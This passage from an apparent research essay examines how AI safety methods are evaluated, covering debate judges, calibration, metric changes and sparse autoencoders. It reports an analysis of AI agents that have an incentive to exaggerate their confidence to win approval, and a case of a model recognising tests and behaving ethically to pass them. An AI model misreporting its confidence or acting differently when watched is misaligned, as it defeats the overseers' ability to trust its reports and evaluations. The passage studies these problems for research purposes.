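The last two columns show how often the judge verified the solution itself when its verdict was correct. The team got these figures by reading transcripts, but read only a sample for code. The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

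Where debate helped, it lowered judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3–10.0 points, while their rejection rate for correct ones stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues note that reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections. Rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

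Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate beats answer-only judging only if the critic is better than the answer-only judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so debate beat answer-only judging by roughly as much as the critic did. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had practically no advantage over the answer-only judge. The hypothesis fits these results, but they formed it from the same five pairings it explains. Testing it would mean predicting the result for new pairings from the critic's advantage alone.

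The gains are limited evidence about debate. Nearly all of them came from the critic's opening statement, an independent critique, and removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. The theory of debate, however, depends on each side being able to answer the other. The critic was also free to give its own opinion. A judge that closely follows an honest critic will get good labels, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when the critic has learned to mislead. Because the judge gave only a verdict, macro-F1 also cannot show whether its confidence was justified.

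### When confidence decides the outcome

Proper scoring rules make honest reporting optimal only if the reporter cares about nothing but the score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI agent that wants permission to act. It reports its probability of success, earns a proper score for the report, and also benefits if it is approved. They prove that, unless approval is worth too much relative to the score, the rule that gives the best approval decisions always gives some agents a reason to misreport.

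For example, suppose a developer wants to approve actions with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in units of the Brier score. By the formula above, an agent with belief p loses (r − p)² on average by reporting r, so it will exaggerate by up to 0.2 to win approval. Approving every report of at least 0.7 would therefore let through agents with beliefs as low as 0.5. Raising the bar to 0.9 lets through exactly the agents with beliefs of at least 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve and show that a suitable one exists for every strictly proper score under the same condition.

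The approvals are then correct, but the reports are not calibrated. Every agent with a belief between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9, and if those beliefs are evenly spread, only about 80% of their actions succeed. The developer must also know how much the agent values approval. If approval is actually worth 0.09, agents with beliefs as low as 0.6 will also report 0.9.

The model describes an agent reporting on its own action, whereas a debate judge reports on someone else's debate. The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues gained nothing from either answer winning, so the conflict did not arise. It could arise if developers gave judges a stake in the confidence they report. Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence when they analysed their data. If they had paid judges for each verdict that met this threshold, a judge who was 70% sure would have had a reason to report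 75%.

### When calibration became an aim

The original debate proposal, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, aimed for good training rewards but did not call for calibrated judges. The judge names a winner, who gets the reward. According to Michael and colleagues, the proposal also had judges vote automatically against a debater caught lying. They dropped this rule in 2023 because real debaters make honest mistakes, and asked judges for probabilities instead. They expected some debates to be too complicated to settle, and wanted judges in those cases to report low confidence rather than be talked into a firm wrong answer.

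Two experiments in 2022 had already found no significant gain in accuracy from debate, so calibration did come after disappointing results. But Michael and colleagues attributed those results to other causes, such as short debates and judges who couldn't ask questions. They built the proper score into their experiment, and accuracy also favoured human debate. They reported that judges remained overconfident when most certain, a finding that does not help their case. With GPT-4 as the debater, accuracy was no better than with consultancy and the calibration errors were nearly equal, at 0.16 and 0.17, so calibration could not have made that result positive.

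Kenton and colleagues, whose results were the most discouraging for debate, defended it by pointing out that their debaters and judges were untrained, and did not mention calibration. Elasky and colleagues turned to reward labels after several years of mixed findings, but they were testing a claim from the original proposal, that debate can supply a better training signal. They also reported the two pairings where debate made no difference. None of these experiments compared a debater trained on a calibrated judge's probabilities with one trained on verdicts alone, which would show whether calibration makes a trained model more honest.

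## Telling a warranted change of metric from moving the goalposts

Medical researchers face the same temptation when a clinical trial goes badly. They measure outcomes such as deaths, blood pressure or days in hospital, and they are supposed to name these in a public registry before the trial starts. If the drug then fails on the main outcome, they may prefer to report another one on which it did better. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any single outcome, and the researchers measure 14 independent outcomes. The chance that it looks effective on at least one is

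1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

so researchers who choose the outcome after seeing the data will have a success to report about half the time.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting rules that require authors to define the outcomes they named beforehand and declare "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The team compared each report with the trial's protocol or registry entry, which together named 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes, about 14 per trial. Only 76% of the primary outcomes were reported as primary, and only 55% of the secondary outcomes were reported at all. Authors also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, about 5.4 per trial, and declared only 13.7% of all the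 outcomes they added. The team wrote correction letters about 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

Some of the journals defended the changes. Goldacre and colleagues quote one reply's objection that naming outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them. The team counted every openly declared change as correct reporting, without judging the reasons. They also added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and declared them.

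Psychologists call a related practice HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, used the word for presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if the researcher had held it all along. His survey data suggested that some forms of it were common even though many people thought them wrong. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputed the harms Kerr had listed, partly because peer review and public data let other people check a hypothesis regardless of when someone thought of it.

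In the disputes over AI methods, concealment is rarely the problem. Nobody hid the fact that attention weights disagreed with gradients or that sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes. Defenders argued openly that a known result mattered less than it seemed, and openness alone can't show whether they were right. These six questions about the objection itself are more useful:

1. Did anyone raise the objection before the result, or would it have applied equally to a good result?
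2. Does the new metric test the original claim?
3. Has anyone checked the new metric against random baselines or cases with known answers?
4. Can the method fail on the new metric, and has it faced strong baselines there?
5. Do the people making the objection also discount earlier successes on the old metric?
6. Do they say what the failure still shows?

### Why these questions

An objection raised before the result can't be an excuse for it. A late objection may still be correct, since a flaw in a test is a flaw whenever someone notices it. But almost every test has flaws, and researchers look harder for them in tests that their own method has failed. A fair way to judge a late objection is to ask whether it would have been just as strong if the method had passed.

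Researchers sometimes object to good results. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. Its interpretability researchers found that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When they subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) thinks the 8% is probably genuine but says it also needs checking, because the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour.

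Whether a new metric tests the original claim is a question of construct validity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that when two tests meant to measure the same trait disagree, either test may be at fault, or the idea of the trait may be. So a researcher may blame the test, but only if the claim was definite enough for others to judge. In their example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Nanda and Marks had a similar disagreement about what sparse autoencoders were supposed to find.

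Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a new measure can rightly replace an old one. People first judged heat by touch, and the expansion of mercury interested them only because it roughly matched what they felt. It became reasonable to trust the thermometer over the hand because different observers got the same reading, the melting point of a material hardly varied between samples, and the kinetic theory eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. A new metric for an AI method can be justified in the same way, if it agrees with the old one in clear cases and then gives steadier results or explains more. Without that kind of support, a defender who changes the metric is only making an excuse. Cronbach and Meehl write that "Rationalization is not construct validation", and that nobody can go on claiming that a test reflects a construct if the results keep coming out negative. Schimmack,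 in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

A metric may fit the claim in principle and still work badly, as the tests with random and perfect autoencoders showed. Where known answers aren't available, weaker checks still help. Chanin lists five properties of a good metric for sparse autoencoders, and only one of them, that the score should rise with true quality, requires known answers. The other four can be checked with compute alone. The score should rise during training, change little when the evaluation is repeated, separate different autoencoders by more than its own random fluctuation, and give the same ranking when a supposedly unimportant setting changes.

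A metric that a method can't fail provides no evidence for the method, but tests that are too easy are more common than tests that are impossible to fail. In Chanin's artificial model, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Weak baselines also make tests too easy. Autoencoder probes that read the whole text lost more than half of their apparent gain once the baselines could read it too.

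A flaw in a metric usually affects high scores as well as low ones. Anyone who rejects probing as a test because sparse autoencoders lost should therefore also stop citing earlier studies in which the autoencoders won. Google DeepMind's team discounted its own successes in this way. After working on better reconstruction, its researchers decided that nobody knew how to interpret an error that was lower but still not zero, and wrote that they had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could give an interpretable account of any activation.

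Finally, even if the test was unfair, a failure usually shows at least that the people who expected the method to pass were wrong about the method or the test. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* lists leaving out predictions that the results didn't support as one of three kinds of HARKing. The DeepMind team instead reported that its prediction about sparse probes had failed.

### How much a failure still counts

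Some defenders accept that a method failed but reply that a good method might have failed too. The argument that a perfect autoencoder could lose a probing test is an example. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much this reply is worth. Suppose a researcher thinks a method is equally likely to be good or bad, a good method fails a certain test with probability 0.6, and a bad one fails it with probability 0.9. After one failure, the probability that the method is good is

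(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4

The defender is right that a good method would probably fail, but the failure still lowers the researcher's confidence from 0.5 to 0.4, because a bad method would fail even more often. Several tests are easier to follow using odds, the probability that the method is good divided by the probability that it is bad. Each failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two failure rates, 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. Three independent failures lower even odds to 8/27, a probability of about 0.23. To cancel the evidence completely, the defender would have to show that good methods fail as often as bad ones.

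A pass on the same test would be much stronger evidence than a failure. A good method passes with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so one pass multiplies the odds that the method is good by 4 and raises the researcher's confidence from 0.5 to 0.8. Defenders who say a test is too hard for good methods therefore imply that passing it would be strong evidence that a method is good, provided that bad methods hardly ever pass.

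The probabilities in this example are invented, but researchers can estimate real ones by running a perfect artificial method, which gives an idea of how often good methods fail, and a random baseline, which gives an idea of how often bad ones do. This is the main practical reason to run both before arguing about what a failure means.

The figure of 0.23 depends on the three failures being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the three tests share a flaw that makes every method fail all of them. If they don't, a good method fails each test with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.8. The chance of failing any single test is still 0.6 for a good method and 0.9 for a bad one. But the chance of failing all three is

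0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.504 for a good method

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.756 for a bad one

and the probability that the method is good after three failures is 0.504/1.26 = 0.4, the same as after one. The extra failures are also evidence that the tests are flawed, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

The failures of sparse autoencoders could similarly share a cause. The two main probing studies used Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 20 of versions of the same model, and the steering benchmark used Gemma Scope autoencoders too. If these are poor examples of the method, they would do badly on all three tests for that reason, which would weaken Smith and colleagues' argument from the number of failures. The probing results that Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced on a Llama model are therefore stronger evidence than another failure on Gemma would be.

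### Metrics that researchers choose after exploring

One objection to the six tests is that exploratory researchers can't fix a metric in advance, because they don't yet know what they will find. DeepMind's later case for "pragmatic interpretability" addresses this objection. Nanda explains that his team has given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, partly because progress was disappointing. They now choose a real goal, which they call a North Star, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. They measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track the goal.

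Proxy tasks don't have to be about practical uses. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and ask colleagues who don't know the objective to find it. They can also make a prediction, such as what effect an intervention will have, and test it. For exploratory projects, the team recommends following one's curiosity for a period fixed in advance, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task on which the new insight helps. The team says "It's fine if the proxy task is post-hoc fit to your insights", but failing to find one after a genuine effort is a bad sign about the project.

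This is reasonable as advice for deciding which projects to continue, but a success that researchers find in this way is weaker evidence than one they predicted. Suppose they try ten independent proxy tasks, each of which a bad method passes with probability 0.1, as in the example above. A bad method will pass at least one with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A good method that passes each of ten tasks with probability 0.4 will almost certainly pass at least one. If the researchers report only that they found a task on which the method works, confidence that the method is good should rise from 0.5 to about 0.6, compared with 0.8 for a single pass on a task they had named in advance. They can recover most of the lost evidence by reporting all ten attempts or by testing the method again on a new task of the same kind. CONSORT asks for this kind of full reporting in trials, and such reporting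 doesn't restrict exploration.

The team's criterion for a good proxy task is that succeeding on it should make researchers more confident that they are closer to the real goal. This commits them to more than it may appear. If a success would raise someone's confidence, a failure must lower it, because otherwise the average of the possible later beliefs would be higher than the present one. In the example above, the method passes with an overall probability of 0.25, and

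0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5

which is the original confidence. Someone who adopts a proxy task by this criterion has therefore agreed in advance that a failure will count, though perhaps not much.

The team also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. If a proxy task stops tracking the goal, the team advises researchers to adjust it or pick another. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the general approach but objects that nobody has explained how to tell when a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal. Without such an explanation, a researcher could blame the proxy task after any failure. The six tests help a little.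 The claim that a task has stopped tracking the goal is much more credible if researchers can point to a plainly useless method that passes the task, like the lie detector, or a plainly useful one that fails it.

Other replies dispute the goal. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends trying to understand networks fully. He argues that this work has good metrics, such as replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and checking that the model still performs well. He admits that the strictest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so they use weaker ones for now. He regards finding flaws in metrics and replacing them as normal for a healthy field. On his account, the replacements get stricter as the methods improve, which is the opposite of moving the goalposts to rescue a method. His openness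 about the zero scores also counts in his favour. But a commenter pointed out that full understanding may be unattainable, and that if ambitious researchers settle for rough arguments about a model, it is unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones. This objection concerns the target claim, so better metrics won't answer it.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a task that could serve both practical and scientific aims: training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour or the results of interventions from the model's internals, while keeping what the assistant has learned accessible to people. The predictions are easy to check, and the assistant presumably has to learn something about the model's structure to make them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is less hopeful that the two aims can share a field, and warns that scores for changing a model's behaviour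 tend to crowd out understanding. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. These disagreements are about what interpretability is for. A researcher who scores badly on usefulness can fairly say that understanding was always the aim, but then has to show that the work produced understanding.

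Another objection is that researchers can't always know in advance what good a discovery will do. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter cited Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda's team agreed that some researchers should work without a planned application, but thought that too many already did. The examples don't count against the six tests, though, because Newton's theory made predictions that could have turned out to be false, whether or not he foresaw its uses.

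### Critics choose metrics too

Critics can abuse the freedom to choose metrics just as defenders can. If a good method fails each test with probability 0.6, a critic who tries ten independent tests will find at least one failure more than 99.9% of the time. Readers learn almost nothing about the method if the critic reports only that failure. The tests for a warranted change of metric therefore have to apply to critics' metrics as well, and several of those have faults. Jain and Wallace gave their search for alternative attention weights far more freedom than any trained model has. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with whichever random baseline did best on each metric, although no single baseline did well on all of them. The check that Makelov and colleagues used to detect misleading directions can also miss one, as it does in their own three-neuron example.

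Kantamneni and colleagues were more careful. They looked for conditions that favoured autoencoders and chose between methods without seeing the test scores. But they tested mainly one layer and used human labels, so a defender of autoencoders can still object to the design.

### The cases compared

The table applies the six questions to the main changes of metric, or objections to one, in the disputes over attention weights, sparse autoencoders, truth probes, interventions and debate. "Partly" usually means that the people involved met some of the question's requirements, or that only some of their claims pass.

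| Change or objection | Would apply to a good result? | Tests the original claim? | Checked on random or known cases? | Can fail, with strong baselines? | Discounts old successes? | Says what the failure shows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: a stricter search for alternative weights | Partly: a free search that found nothing would have been strong evidence | Yes: whether weights explain the prediction | Partly: equal weights and repeated training, no known explanation | Yes: attention mostly did badly | Yes: rejects attention where a model doesn't need it | Yes: weights are easy to manipulate |
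| Attention: plausible explanations are enough | Yes: the distinction holds either way | No: the experiment was about faithfulness | No: no human readers | Not tested | Yes: a convincing heatmap no longer proves faithfulness | Yes: warns people who want a faithful account |
| Autoencoders: probing instead of reconstruction | Yes: critics raised it while scores were improving | Partly: usefulness stands in for understanding | Partly: follows known quality, but random versions score fairly well | Yes: five baselines, 113 datasets | Yes: including the critics' own designs | Yes: limits the verdict to probing |
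| Autoencoders: a perfect one could lose at probing | Partly: the logic holds, but builders had predicted a win | Partly: fits a modest claim, not a crisp and complete one | Not yet | Not yet: hardly any trials of a replacement | Partly: Marks doubted one of his own successes | Partly: Marks lowered his hopes for interpretability |
| Autoencoders: judge them by discovery | Partly: the rule came after the results | Partly: one of several original hopes | Partly: one game had a planted objective | Yes: won some comparisons, but simple methods did well in others | Yes: concedes that they may be worse on known concepts | Yes: accepts the negative results |
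| Autoencoders: drop two benchmark metrics | Yes: they also misjudge good autoencoders | Yes: still autoencoder quality | Yes: a perfect autoencoder and artificial data | Yes: the remaining metrics can expose bad ones | Yes: designs that relied on them need new evidence | No failure in dispute |
| Truth probes: causal effect instead of accuracy | Yes: the target was high accuracy | Yes for what the model uses, no for flagging falsehoods | Partly: a direction for likely text came close | Yes: some accurate probes had little effect | Yes: accuracy no longer shows use | Yes: researchers reported both scores |
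| Interventions: answers flipped instead of log-odds | Yes: one side had used it since 2020 | Disputed: two ideas of explanation | Partly: a three-neuron network | Yes: the disputed direction flipped 4.2% | Partly: rejects successes on a single pair of facts | Partly: accepts that such directions are common |
| Debate: incentive instead of judge accuracy | Yes: a judge who trusts an honest model looks accurate | Yes: the proposal concerned training | Partly: a judge who believes everything scores 0 | Yes: the score can be negative, and the judge alone is a baseline | Yes: discounts accuracy due to already honest models | Partly: gives the link to the judge's score in one form of debate |
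| Debate: calibration as well as accuracy | Yes: part of the experiment's design | Partly: matters for rewards, but not in the 2018 proposal | Partly: a judge who always says 50% exposes one measure | Yes: judges were overconfident when most certain | Partly: confident errors also lower the score of human debate | Yes: accuracy stayed in the results |

The answers can't simply be added up, because some questions matter more than others. An objection that appeared only after the result deserves more scrutiny, but it may be correct. A new metric that tests a different claim can't support the original one, however well it does on the other questions. This is why appealing to plausible explanations does little to defend attention weights, although Wiegreffe and Pinter were candid about the limits of that appeal. Defending a truth probe as a monitor has the same weakness if the original claim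 was about what the model knows.

Most of these changes of metric could have produced results that hurt their proposers' case, and several did. The appeal to plausibility and the claim that a perfect autoencoder could lose remain untested. Both give a sensible reason to doubt that a bad score refutes the method, but defenders haven't yet shown that the method does well on the metric they prefer. Until someone tests this, these replies can only weaken the negative evidence, as in the Bayesian example.

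Researchers most often skip checking a metric against known answers. Only the decision to drop two autoencoder benchmarks rests on a full check, using both a perfect autoencoder and artificial data. In the other cases, researchers had a toy network, a single useful control or nothing at all. This is partly because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real language model's answer. Debate researchers don't have this excuse, because they usually know the right answers to the questions. Before running any debates, they could find out how much a proposed score rewards a judge who guesses, trusts everybody or is always right.

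The disputes also differ in how much a new metric could change. In debate, the proposed score for incentives gives nearly the same ranking as judge accuracy, so accepting the objection would change little. For truth probes, accuracy and causal effect can rank the same probes in opposite orders, so the choice of metric can determine which probe looks best. The argument about autoencoders depends less on the metric than on which of several early hopes a person held, and Marks had put his on record before the bad results.

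Defenders can avoid most of these questions by keeping the metric and improving the method. Arad and colleagues did this when they chose better latents for steering and scored them on the benchmark where autoencoders had done badly. Readers didn't have to ask whether the metric fitted the claim, only whether the comparison was fair and whether the improved autoencoders beat prompting. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, and the autoencoders didn't beat prompting.
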